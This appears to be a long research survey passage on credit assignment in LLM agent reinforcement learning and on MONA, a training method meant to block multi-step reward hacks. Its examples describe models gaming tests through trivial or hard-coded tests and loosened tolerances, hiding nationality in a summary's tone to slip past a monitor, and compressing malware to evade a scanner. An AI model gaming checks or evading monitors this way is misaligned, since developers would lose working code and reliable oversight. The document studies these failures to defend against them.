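Chen and colleagues did their own training runs with several methods on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science tasks. The token-level PPO in the table passes credit across turns, and Turn-PPO gives each turn a single advantage.

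| Method | Credit unit | Sokoban, sparse rewards | Sokoban, dense rewards | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Episode | 28.7 | 60.9 | 38.1 |
| GiGPO | Turn, plus a term for the episode | 63.8 | 47.7 | 40.2 |
| PPO | Token | 35.4 | 29.2 | 40.6 |
| Turn-PPO | Turn | 78.1 | 78.7 | 50.7 |
| VETTA | Token, around the turn's average | 84.9 | 80.7 | 52.2 |

Moving to Turn-PPO accounts for most of the improvement over uniform credit, and the token adjustment adds between 1.5 and 7 points. Token-level PPO did worse than GRPO on Sokoban with dense rewards, so finer credit isn't always better. The Sokoban figures average three rounds of sampling from each trained model, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs. The value of $\alpha$ also differed across benchmarks, from 0.25 to 3.

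VETTA also led on ALFWorld and WebShop. With the 7-billion-parameter model, its success rates were 95.5 per cent on ALFWorld and 76.0 per cent on WebShop, compared with 90.2 and 75.2 per cent for GiGPO and 77.6 and 66.1 per cent for GRPO. Chen and colleagues took the GiGPO and GRPO figures from GiGPO's paper instead of retraining the methods.

An experiment on WebShop with the 1.5-billion-parameter model compared two ways of combining the two kinds of credit. Adding them directly gave a success rate of 55.0 per cent, and centring the token credit first raised it to 72.8 per cent. A simpler critic that learned only turn values reached 68.0 per cent, so token credit probably adds closer to 5 points than to 18.

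VETTA's critic keeps only the first two of the original model's 28 layers. This cut the time spent on the critic by about 87 per cent on ALFWorld and 91 per cent on WebShop, and success rates were higher than with all 28 layers.

### Rewarding individual turns

All the methods so far estimate how a turn affected an existing reward. A developer can also score each turn directly, for example by checking whether a search returned the answer. Wei and colleagues compare three arrangements: a reward for the final answer only, a final-answer reward plus turn rewards that all arrive at the end, and turn rewards that each arrive at the turn they score.

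If the rewards are identical and there is no discounting, the last two arrangements have the same expected policy gradient and differ only in noise.

In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-7B could search Wikipedia once and then had to answer a trivia question. The table shows average rewards on held-out questions after training with variants of GRPO.

| Rewards in training | Valid search (maximum 0.2) | Answer among the results (maximum 0.5) | Correct answer (maximum 1) |
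|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turn rewards paid at the end | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Turn rewards paid at each turn | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

After training on the final answer alone, the agent made no valid searches and gave no correct answers, although the same model had scored 0.05 for correct answers before training.

Rewarding each turn changed the training objective as well as the timing of the reward, because the method standardises the turn rewards and the final reward separately before adding them. If half the searches in a group receive 0.2 and the rest receive nothing, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for a right and a wrong answer. A valid search therefore counts for far more than its nominal reward.

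This variant also becomes impractical as episodes get longer, because it samples a group of alternatives at every turn before the last. With eight alternatives and five turns, it needs $8^4 = 4{,}096$ episodes per question. Every episode in a group must also have the same number of turns.

PPO needs no extra episodes, since it can attach each reward to the last token of its turn. Across seven question-answering datasets, with up to four turns per question, PPO with turn rewards answered 44.7 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 43.2 per cent with a reward for the final answer only. Wei and colleagues describe this as a 3.5 per cent improvement, which is a relative figure. Turn rewards also raised the share of correctly formatted episodes from 89.5 to 99.9 per cent. Part of the gain in accuracy may come from better formatting, because a badly formatted answer can't score.

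The gap was larger on Sokoban, where PPO solved 38 per cent of puzzles with only a final reward, 51 per cent with turn rewards given at the end and 66 per cent with turn rewards given at each turn. The last two versions appear to use the same rewards, so the Sokoban results are better evidence that timing matters than the search results. In the search experiments, the turn rewards came from a language-model judge, while the version rewarded at the end used a different set of rewards.

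### Paying for tool calls

Rewards for tool calls have the same weakness as rewards for reasoning steps, because the agent decides how many calls to make. Suppose solving a task earns a reward of 1, and a developer adds 0.1 for every valid call to teach the agent to use its tools. Ten useless calls then earn as much as solving the task. An agent that can't solve the task gets the most reward by making valid calls until it reaches the turn limit.

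Giving the bonus only in successful episodes would stop this, but an agent that can already solve the task would still get more reward by adding calls. Giving the bonus for only the first call works better, though the agent may still make one call it doesn't need.

The judge that Wei and colleagues used for their search agents shows how a penalty can change these incentives. It gives a search turn 0.1 for correct formatting and another 0.3 if the results help find the answer. It then subtracts a penalty multiplied by the number of searches so far, so the deduction grows with each search. The table shows the net reward for a correctly formatted search at each of the three penalties they tested.

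| Search | Helpful, no penalty | Helpful, penalty 0.1 | Helpful, penalty 0.3 | Unhelpful, penalty 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Third | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Total | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

With no penalty, three helpful searches earn more than the 1 point for a correct answer. In training, the agent's use of turns became excessive or erratic, which harmed its accuracy. With a penalty of 0.1, which worked best, the agent cut unnecessary searches early on and settled at a stable number of turns. A penalty of 0.3 lowered accuracy, which fits the table, where even a helpful second search loses points at that penalty.

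Even in the best setting, an agent could repeat a successful search and earn another 0.2, because the judge is told to assess whether the results are helpful, not whether they are new. The limit of four turns keeps this incentive small. A stricter judge could compare each result with the earlier ones. StepSearch, another method for training search agents, does something similar by rewarding information gain and penalising redundancy. In Wei and colleagues' comparison, its released model answered only 37.3 per cent of questions correctly, but the models compared differed in more than their rewards.

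Agents can make redundant tool calls even when they get no reward for making them. In a transcript that Wei and colleagues give as an example of bad formatting, an agent was asked in which Indian sea people find pearls. It searched four times with nearly the same words and never gave an answer.

They also tested a version of PPO that splits each episode into separate turns and trains on each as if it were a complete task. With turn rewards, this agent often earned high scores for individual turns but failed to answer the question. It was correct 29.3 per cent of the time, against 44.7 per cent for the version that trained on whole episodes. The split version reached only 33.5 per cent when it used just the reward for the final answer, so the rewards for searching weren't the only cause of its low accuracy.

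## Stopping credit from flowing back between steps

Wei and colleagues' split agent probably did badly because its searches got no credit for the final answer. But a developer may want to cut off that credit when the agent can cheat to raise the final score. Credit from a later reward makes an early step more likely, whether that step sets up good work or an exploit.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a training method that stops credit from flowing back from later steps to earlier ones. It trains each step only on that step's own reward plus approval, which is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The method is meant to prevent exploits that the overseer can't recognise.

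### Hacks that need more than one step

In a **single-step reward hack**, the policy takes an undesired action and receives a high reward. In a **multi-step reward hack**, it follows an undesired strategy over several steps and achieves a high return, where at least two of the steps are needed together and none of them is enough alone. A step ends when the policy receives a reward or a reply that it could respond to, so an agent's step is usually a turn.

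Episode B in the coding example is a single-step hack, because the edit alone makes the test pass. In a multi-step version, the agent could use its first turn to loosen the test's settings, so that a roughly correct number counts as correct, and then write a crude shortcut instead of a repair. The unrepaired code still fails the loosened test, and the shortcut would fail the strict test, but the shortcut passes the loosened one.

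Suppose the agent loosens the settings half the time. In the next turn, it attempts an honest repair half the time and writes the shortcut otherwise. An honest repair succeeds one time in three under either setting, while the shortcut passes only with loose settings, so the test passes 1/6 of the time with strict settings and 2/3 of the time with loose ones. The overseer doesn't foresee the exploit but finds the change of settings slightly odd and gives it less approval.

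| First turn | Approval | Average test result later | Advantage with later credit | Advantage without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the settings strict | 0.5 | 0.17 | −0.15 | +0.10 |
| Loosen the settings | 0.3 | 0.67 | +0.15 | −0.10 |

Even slight doubt from the overseer makes loosening less likely, unless the step also gets credit for the later test result, which outweighs the doubt. So scoring each step, as process reward models do, doesn't prevent multi-step hacks by itself. The agent learns to take steps that look good and also lead to a high final score, however that score is reached.

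Cutting the credit stops the later reward from reinforcing the first half of the hack, which is loosening the settings. If the agent happens to loosen them anyway, the shortcut passes and training reinforces taking it, so the agent can still learn to use the shortcut when the settings allow it.

Farquhar and colleagues consider multi-step hacks harder to detect than single-step ones because there are more possible sequences of actions, early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones, and a long plan can lead to situations that no human has seen before. MONA is meant to leave developers with only single-step hacks, in the hope that other methods can catch them.

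### What MONA optimises

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best action $a$ in state $s_i$ maximises its immediate reward plus the expected rewards of all later steps:

$$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

MONA replaces the sum over later steps with approval:

$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the step's own reward, which is often zero until the task is finished, and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. Training optimises each step only for these immediate rewards, but the overseer considers later effects when giving approval, so the agent can still learn to take a step that helps only later. It learns this from the overseer's prediction of those effects instead of from what happened.

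To implement MONA, a developer splits each episode into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward and runs an ordinary policy-gradient update. Every token in a step still receives credit for that step's full reward. Reward targeting instead separates credit within a response, between the reasoning and the output.

Approval could come from human ratings, a hand-written rule or a model trained to imitate an overseer. The agent could also explain its action before the overseer judges it, although that gives the agent more opportunity to mislead the overseer within the step. The main restriction is that approval must not depend on observing what the action led to.

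### What each agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues support the method with a theorem about causal influence diagrams. These diagrams have an arrow from each decision or event to whatever it directly affects, and mark the quantities being maximised as utilities. Everitt and colleagues showed in 2021 that an agent has an incentive to control something if and only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to a utility.

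In the theorem, $s_i$ is the state that action $a_i$ directly affects. When choosing $a_i$:

- An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every state from $s_i$ to $s_T$ and every reward from $r_i$ to $r_T$.
- A MONA agent has an incentive to control $s_i$, $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$, but no later state or reward.

The proof follows the arrows. An action can affect any later reward through the states in between:

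$$a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow s_{i+1} \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow s_j \rightarrow r_j$$

In ordinary training, every $r_j$ on such a path is a utility for the current decision. In MONA, the only utilities for that decision are $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$, and no arrow leads from a later state to either of them. The coding agent therefore has no incentive to influence the later test result when it chooses the settings.

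The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. The theorem also assumes the diagram is correct. If the overseer waits to see the next state before judging, there is an arrow from $s_{i+1}$ to $r_i^A$, and the agent has an incentive to control that state too. That added incentive may sometimes be worth accepting. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say approval shouldn't depend on an action's real consequences, but a commenter recommends showing the overseer the immediate result when the agent operates a computer, to avoid simple mistakes.

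### Writing tests and then passing them

Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on two tasks with two steps each. In the first task, the model reads a description of a programming problem, writes ten tests for it and then writes code to pass them. The task represents work in which developers rely on the agent to help define success.

A fixed copy of the same model scores the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but its instructions don't include checking whether the tests cover the whole problem. The code's score is the share of the model's own tests that it passes, minus 0.002 for each character. The test score has a tenth of the weight of the code score.

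Both training methods used the same step rewards and differed only in whether the code's reward counted towards the update for writing tests. Under ordinary training it did, so tests that made the code easier to write could earn much more than the 0.1 given for perfect tests. MONA used only the test score for that update.

Across ten random seeds for each method, ordinary training achieved a higher measured return than MONA, but the resulting code did worse on good tests that the model hadn't written. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model had learned to write correct but trivial tests. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and submitted a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model called Python's sorting function, which took eight more characters and reduced its reward by 0.016.

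It is less obvious why MONA didn't also produce trivial tests. Trivial tests are correct, so a grader that checked only correctness would score them as highly as thorough ones. MONA co-author David Lindner gave two explanations in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. The starting model didn't tend to write trivial tests, and MONA gave it no reason to start. The grader also probably had some preference for thorough tests, even though its instructions covered only correctness. Lindner said the team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much each factor mattered.

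The setup was also partly artificial. Gemini already solved these problems well, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They believe this affected what the model explored during training.

The model also sometimes found a single-step hack, writing code that checked for each test input and returned the expected output. MONA isn't designed to prevent this, but in this experiment the length penalty outweighed the reward gained from the hack.

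### Hiding nationality in a loan summary

In the second task, the model summarises a loan application, then accepts or rejects the application after reading only the summary. The researchers generated the data so that every Welsh applicant should be accepted and every English applicant rejected, while the applicant's cash flow predicts the correct decision 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision scores +1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

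The developer in this scenario wants the model to ignore nationality. A monitor, also Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads the summary and deducts up to 1 point if it mentions or alludes to nationality. The model has no private reasoning text, so the monitor sees everything the model writes.

Both methods again used the same rewards, this time with five seeds each. Ordinary training reached a nearly perfect decision score, which is impossible without using nationality, yet the monitor's average penalty was below 0.002. MONA scored about 0.4 and also avoided the monitor's penalties.

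To confirm the cause, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The decision that counted as correct stayed the same. The ordinary model's reward fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed.

The ordinary model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher whose expenses nearly equalled her income, the model wrote that she had a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed her nationality to English and kept her finances the same, the summary included a warning that she had very little disposable income.

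The monitor's penalty doesn't seem to have caused this concealment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so the model earned points for mentioning nationality. The model still left it out and encoded it in the tone. The researchers think Gemini already tended not to mention nationality, which made it easier for the model to discover that it could encode it in the tone. This differs from feedback spillover, where the penalty itself changes the reasoning.

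Ordinary training doesn't always produce a multi-step hack. In a third language-model environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each could afford to pay more than the other in half of them. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried signalling their limits, for example through the size of an opening bid, but then returned to bidding up to those limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers consider the result inconclusive and suspect problems with the training setup.

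### When approval depends on outcomes

The loan hack returned when approval no longer came from a monitor's rating of the summary. Instead, a frozen model made the decision from the summary, and the resulting reward served as approval. The summary writer no longer got credit for its own later decision, so it couldn't develop a private code for passing information to its later decision step. It learned to sway the frozen model through tone instead, and nationality again determined the decisions.

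To help explain why this worked, the researchers ran a separate analysis in which they showed summaries from the ordinary training runs to a frozen decision-maker and compared its reward with that of the trained model. The gap was small early in training, so the summaries could sway a decision-maker that had never been trained to decode them. The gap later widened as the trained model became better at using the hints in its own summaries. Ordinary training therefore first found a hack that needed little coordination between the steps, then a better one that needed more.

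The same problem rules out credit from sampled continuations, such as VinePPO's. If approval is the average future return when the current policy continues from a step, then the step's own reward plus its approval averages out to its expected return. Training each step separately on that sum gives the same expected gradient as ordinary training, so later reward still reaches earlier steps. In the coding example, loosening the settings would again get 0.67 and keeping them strict would get 0.17.

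Process reward models trained on labels from sampled continuations have the same flaw, because their scores come from the outcomes of those continuations. A model trained on people's judgements of steps can avoid it if they didn't see what the steps led to.

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| How the overseer decides on approval | Main drawback |
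|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help if the overseer took over | Limits the agent to plans that the overseer could complete |
| Predicts whether the action will help if the agent continues | The overseer may misjudge the action |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score without saying that it comes from a hack |
| Takes over in a simulator or the real environment and uses the resulting score | The action may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
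| Lets the agent continue in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent continue in the real environment | Identical to ordinary reinforcement learning |

The main language-model experiments used the second method, with a language model as the overseer. The frozen-model experiment resembled the fourth method. The researchers left testing the whole range in a realistic setting to later work.

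### Few follow-up studies

There seem to be few replications or extensions of MONA. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studies a small grid world from the original paper. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can hack the reward by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in, which earns two rewards.

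Heath confirms from the results released with the original paper that an agent trained with ordinary PPO hacked in 91.5 per cent of cases. The MONA agent never did, and it behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. This check does not show whether a new full training run would give the same results.

In that experiment, MONA used ideal approval, calculated from a policy that already did the task as intended. Heath instead calculated approval as the difference between the predictions of two small classifiers, one for intended behaviour and one for hacking. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time.

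This is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails at the task rarely gets a chance to hack. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most configurations only once. Longer training could make the agent more useful, but it could also cause the hack to return.

No comparable follow-up seems to exist for the language-model tasks. The researchers released code for the grid world and described how they generated the loan dataset, but said they couldn't release the dataset directly. According to a comment on their blog post, the core team has moved on to other work.

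### Plans that the overseer can't foresee

MONA can prevent an agent from learning strategies that are good for reasons the overseer doesn't understand. Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA.

In Go, missing that move is only a disadvantage, because the rules define winning perfectly. When the reward is flawed, a baffling strategy that scores well could be a discovery or a hack, and the overseer may not be able to tell which. MONA gives up both kinds of strategy.

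How much performance an agent loses when credit doesn't flow back between steps depends on how much easier it is to judge a good action than to think of one. Lindner says he often recognises a good research proposal that he wouldn't have come up with, so he expects training on approval to take an agent well beyond its overseer's ability. Filan notes that commentators took Move 37 seriously once they had seen it, but that some opening moves discovered by AI programs make sense only after looking about ten moves ahead. He suggests training a Go program with a strong amateur's estimates of each position as the approval signal, to measure how far it could surpass the amateur.

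Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if approval equals the expected future return under an expert's policy, the policy that maximises MONA's objective achieves at least as much return as the expert from every state. If approval instead comes from an optimal policy, the MONA policy is optimal too. But both results define return by the task's own reward. If that reward is flawed, the optimal policy may be a hack, and approval based on that policy would train the model to hack.

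They don't recommend MONA for current systems unless a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. Otherwise, they think developers should improve monitoring first.

### An overseer who imagines the wrong future

Richard Ngo's *Arguments against myopic training* (2020) challenges the idea that short-sighted optimisation removes the incentive for long-term manipulation. In Filan's summary, an overseer judges an action by imagining where it will lead. If that future would fool the overseer, they will approve, and so reward, the first step towards it.

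Filan gives the example of an AI writing a book. The overseer reads the opening paragraph and imagines a finished book that sells well, without realising that the book will be propaganda for AI. The overseer approves of the paragraph, so training reinforces the start of a plan that the overseer would have rejected if they had understood it.

The risk is greatest when the overseer foresees the high score but not the bad way the agent will get it. In the coding example, an overseer might correctly predict that looser settings will help the test pass and mistake this for progress. An overseer who didn't foresee the higher pass rate would not have this reason to approve, and one who understood the whole plan would object.

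Lindner accepts that a policy could do well under MONA while carrying out a multi-step hack. But he thinks training is unlikely to find such a policy, because the early steps of a hack usually look strange or pointless to a person. He finds it hard to think of realistic cases in which a human overseer would predict the outcome well but miss the problem with the steps leading to it, though he agrees that a prediction market could fail this way.

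Filan replies that training could reach such a policy gradually. An AI that makes chemicals might happen to produce one that would make the overseer slightly woozy and easier to please. If the overseer foresees being pleased and counts that as a good sign, each small step in that direction earns more approval. Lindner sees this as the outcome leaking into the approval and says the team has no general method for preventing it.

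This objection seems right about what MONA can guarantee. The theorem rules out an incentive from later rewards, but not one that the overseer reintroduces through a mistaken prediction. The main experiments don't show how often people make that mistake, because their graders checked narrow properties of a single step and weren't asked to predict its consequences.

### Plans the model can already make

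A model may be able to plan without having learned it from later rewards, because pretraining on text by people who plan could be enough. In their blog post, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe a model that reasons about its goals within an episode and takes a step that commits it to a longer plan. MONA doesn't reward this, but they acknowledge that an agent selected by training for other reasons might do it anyway.

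The MONA paper offers no guarantee that the method will remove a plan the agent already follows, but one grid-world experiment shows that it can. Training started from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA replaced this hack with the intended behaviour in about as many steps as learning that behaviour from scratch. The published curve shows the best of three runs, but the others were similar.

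That experiment used ideal approval, which was higher for the intended behaviour than for the hack. A real overseer might see no difference between a harmless step and one that prepares a hack. If both get the same reward and approval, the expected update favours neither, and the model keeps the habit it started with. A coding agent that already tended to loosen test settings would probably keep doing so if the overseer saw nothing odd about it.

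## How much strategy fits inside one approved step

MONA blocks credit only between steps. A step ends with a reward or a reply that the agent could respond to, but this rule doesn't limit how much the agent can write first. In Farquhar and colleagues' coding experiment, a single step could contain up to 4,096 tokens.

Every token in a step shares that step's reward and approval, so the first token gets credit for anything later in the step that raises either. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to make its plan look as good as possible and to do as much as it can in its one step. If the agent can fit a hack that would normally take two steps into one, it is no longer a multi-step hack.

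### Three sizes for the same task

The coding agent's 100 tokens could make up 100 steps, three steps or one.

| Size of a step | Approvals per episode | What the overseer sees at each approval |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 100 | A fragment such as a bracket or part of a word |
| One turn, such as a file edit | 3 | Which file the agent changes, and how |
| One script | 1 | The whole plan |

A developer could make every token a step by having the overseer approve each one, since a reward ends a step. Most of these approvals would be guesses, because an overseer can't tell whether an opening bracket is useful. The token that names the test file is an exception, because it reveals what the agent is about to edit.

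A file edit is easier to judge. The overseer can read it, see that it changes the test instead of the source code, and withhold approval.

The agent could instead write one script that loosens the test's settings, writes the shortcut, runs the test and prints a report, so that the test result arrives within the step. Suppose the approvals and success rates are the same as when the agent made the two edits separately, and the four possible scripts are equally likely.

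| What the script does | Approval | Average test result | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the settings, attempts a repair | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.83 | +0.02 |
| Keeps the settings, writes the shortcut | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.32 |
| Loosens the settings, attempts a repair | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.63 | −0.18 |
| Loosens the settings, writes the shortcut | 0.3 | 1 | 1.30 | +0.48 |

Averaged over the last two rows, loosening the settings has an advantage of +0.15, the same as in ordinary training. When the edits were separate steps, its advantage under MONA was −0.10.

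The overseer now has the advantage of seeing both halves of the hack at once. But mild suspicion isn't enough to make the honest repair score higher than the hack. The overseer would have to give the hack an approval below −0.17.

MONA may even encourage the agent to write such scripts. An agent that makes only a careful first edit gets 0.5 for that step. One that attempts the whole repair in a single script averages 0.83, because its step includes the test result. This resembles the blank-line exploit, in which a model merged its reasoning steps and so avoided a deduction for each one. If the agent can decide how much to put in a step, the developer needs a separate limit on step size, such as one file per call.

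### Code as an action

Real agents can already put several tool calls into one action. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares plain text, JSON and Python code as formats for an agent's actions. In its method, CodeAct, each action is Python code that can store results, pass one tool's output to another, and repeat the same sequence of calls for every item in a list. With text or JSON, the agent had to take a separate action for each item.

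"Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents" tested 17 language models on 82 tasks, with their actions written as code, text or JSON. The tasks typically required several tools, and models had at most ten turns for each. Code had the highest success rate for 12 of the models. The best model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, solved 74.4 per cent of tasks with code, 53.7 per cent with text and 52.4 per cent with JSON. It averaged 5.5 turns with code and 7.7 with text. These models are old, but the result shows why developers might want large actions for reasons unrelated to safety.

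A script can also make decisions while it runs. Suppose the coding agent's script tries the shortcut, checks whether the test passes, and loosens the settings only if it doesn't. The policy can't respond to the test result until the script finishes, so by MONA's definition this is all one step. Farquhar and colleagues hypothesise that several steps are harder to evaluate than one step of similar length because each reply creates new branches. But a script with an if-statement also has branches, which weakens this reason for expecting single steps to be easier to judge.

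The MONA paper gives a hypothetical example that depends on where a step ends. An agent trained to make money discovers that it can send ransomware by email, but a scanner checks all outgoing code. Ordinary training might teach the agent to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. The paper argues that MONA wouldn't, because compressing the code earns no extra approval. This argument holds if compressing and sending are separate steps. If one script does both, the scanner's result arrives within the step, and training can reinforce the compression.

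A step can also have effects after it ends. In his interview with Lindner, Filan imagines an AI that sets up another optimiser, such as a computer program or a company, and gives it a goal. The overseer can predict that the optimiser will achieve the goal but not how. Lindner replies that an overseer who approves of this has in effect approved in advance of anything that achieves the goal. Filan says a rule against creating optimisers would be hard to apply because so many things count as one, arguably including a conversation with a friend.

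### The argument for small steps

The argument for small steps has two premises:

1. Smaller steps are easier to judge.
2. When credit stops at the end of each step, a hack that needs several steps earns nothing extra for its early steps.

If both are true, a developer should make steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate.

The reasons to think multi-step hacks are harder to detect also support the first premise. Farquhar and colleagues add that single-step hacks are usually less dangerous, because the developer can choose a step size that limits what each step can do. They expect such hacks to lead mostly to useless behaviour.

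Mistakes in judging small steps can also be easy to correct. One reply to their blog post gives the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on "Menu" when the agent should have clicked "Book". The overseer can see the history, so they can approve going back at the next step. Such mistakes make the agent inefficient but probably not useless.

But an action's length doesn't reliably predict its effects. A one-line command can delete every file in a project, so limiting steps to 60 tokens makes them quick to read but not necessarily safe.

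### Whether shorter is easier to judge

Recent studies give the first premise only partial support. The most direct test of session length, *The Oversight Gap* (2026), used seven language models to monitor agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. When the models had two sessions to compare and a rule to apply, their average accuracy fell smoothly as sessions became longer, but the models differed widely. Two of the seven were nearly perfect on short sessions and barely better than chance on long ones. Their results on short sessions did not predict this drop, so a developer would have to test each overseer on sessions as long as those it will judge.

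Monitors given only one session were between 49.6 and 50.3 per cent accurate at every session length. Shortening the session didn't help, because the monitors still lacked the information they needed. The same could happen to an overseer who sees the new test settings but not the old ones.

Long runs can also be easy to judge if the question is clear. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the boundaries set for their work, and uses a language model to judge entire runs. An expert checked 100 long runs that had failed an automatic test, and the judge had found all 36 violations that the expert identified. With the sample reweighted to represent all the failing runs, the judge correctly cleared 90.5 per cent of those without a violation. Under MONA, the overseer has to predict whether a step will be useful later, which is a broader question than whether an agent went outside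 its permitted scope.

Context can matter more than length. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), a judge ranked the actions in each run, first using only the history up to each action and then using progressively more of what followed. An action's rank based on the full run differed from its initial rank by an average of 3.30 positions. In one household task, the judge initially gave low scores to the steps that prepared for heating a mug, then raised those scores when the later context showed what the steps were for. It gave a repeated look at the room a low score throughout, because the history alone showed that the action was redundant.

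MONA's overseer, like a judge that sees only the history, must evaluate an action without considering what it led to. The overseer may therefore undervalue useful preparation, which is a reason to make steps larger, so that the preparation and its purpose appear together. But this limitation also helps MONA protect against hacks, because an overseer who can't see what a strange step is for is less likely to approve of preparation for one.

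These studies vary session length or the amount of context. No study seems to measure how accurately an overseer judges a single action as it grows from one edit to a long script. Even if one did, accuracy on ordinary scripts would probably overstate accuracy during training, when the policy learns to write whatever the overseer scores highly.

### Steps that are harmless one at a time

Even if the second premise holds, a sequence of approved steps may be unsafe. Farquhar and colleagues accept that each step toward a serious multi-step hack might also be the one that looks best to people.

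Very small steps can make this more likely. Suppose the coding agent doubles the test's tolerance for error in each of ten edits. The final test is 1,024 times as tolerant as the original, but an overseer who compares each edit only with the version before it sees a factor of two every time. If the agent made the whole change at once, the overseer would probably notice. MONA gives the agent no incentive to split up the change, but it doesn't penalise the agent for doing so if each small edit looks as good as the alternatives. Comparing every edit with the original file would solve this problem, but the overseer would have more to read.

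### Hacks that already fit

In the coding experiment, the model sometimes hard-coded the answers to its own tests within a single step, even without a script that calls tools. Lindner told Filan that this happened more often under ordinary training than under MONA.

The penalty for long code made this hack score lower than a genuine solution, but only because the problems were easy. At 0.002 per character, ten hard-coded branches of 35 characters, one for each test, would lose 0.70 and score 0.30. A genuine solution of 60 characters that passed every test would score 0.88. On a harder problem, a genuine attempt might take 300 characters and pass only four of the ten tests, which would score −0.20, below the 0.30 for hard-coded answers.

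A person reading the code would spot this hack immediately, which supports the claim that single-step hacks are easier to detect. But the automated reward depended only on the test results and the character count. Recognising a hack helps only if the overseer's judgement affects the reward.

### Explanations that win approval

Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting the agent explain its action can make single-step hacking more likely. The explanation is part of the step, so training reinforces explanations that raise the approval, whether or not they are accurate.

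Suppose the agent explains that it is loosening the test's settings because rounding errors make strict comparisons unreliable. This is sometimes a good reason, and it might raise the approval for loosening from 0.3 to 0.6, above the 0.5 for keeping the settings strict. MONA would then make loosening more likely, even though the edit gets no credit for the later test result. An agent that can write a longer explanation has more opportunities to find one that raises approval.

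A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post suggests having two AI debaters argue about which of two possible steps is better, with a human deciding. The human would be told to value understandable steps as well as progress, so a leap they couldn't follow would count as worse than reaching the same conclusion through several steps that each made sense. This would encourage the agent to keep its steps small enough to understand, without a fixed limit on their size. The commenter acknowledges that this works only if the debaters don't mislead the human too.

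### The cost of each approval

Smaller steps require more approvals. In the same discussion, another commenter imagines a training run of 10 trillion tokens divided into a trillion basic actions, with three models spending 10,000 tokens debating each one. Each action would contain ten tokens, and judging it would take 1,000 times as many tokens as writing it. In a reply, someone recommends much larger steps, each containing perhaps 100 of these actions. If each debate still took 10,000 tokens, judging a step would take ten times as many tokens as writing it.

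That still takes a lot of resources, and a larger step might need a longer debate. Lindner told Filan that approval probably uses more resources than MONA saves by not passing credit between steps. Faster learning might make up for some of the difference, since in some experiments agents trained with MONA found good first steps more easily and then explored further from them. He said the question of efficiency remained open.

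Lindner also described a more practical scale, where a developer might let an agent work for an hour and judge whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result. He said ordinary training on human preferences already resembles MONA because it usually optimises a single response. But an agent that works for an hour receives many replies from its environment, so the hour contains many steps by the paper's definition. Optimising it as a whole therefore brings back some multi-step incentives.

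### Looking a few steps ahead

Farquhar and colleagues describe a compromise between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning, called **M-step myopia**. Each action gets credit for the rewards of a fixed number of steps, $M$, and approval covers what comes after:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M-1} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r^I(s_j, a_j) + r^A(s_{i+M-1}, a_{i+M-1})\right]$$

With $M = 1$, this is MONA. (The paper's formula counts $M$ slightly differently, but this version matches the numbering in the experiments.) With $M = 2$, the coding agent's first edit gets credit for the test result that follows its second edit, so training can again reinforce loosening the settings.

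Discounting also reduces the influence of later rewards, but gradually. M-step myopia gives rewards within the horizon their usual weight and rewards beyond it no direct weight.

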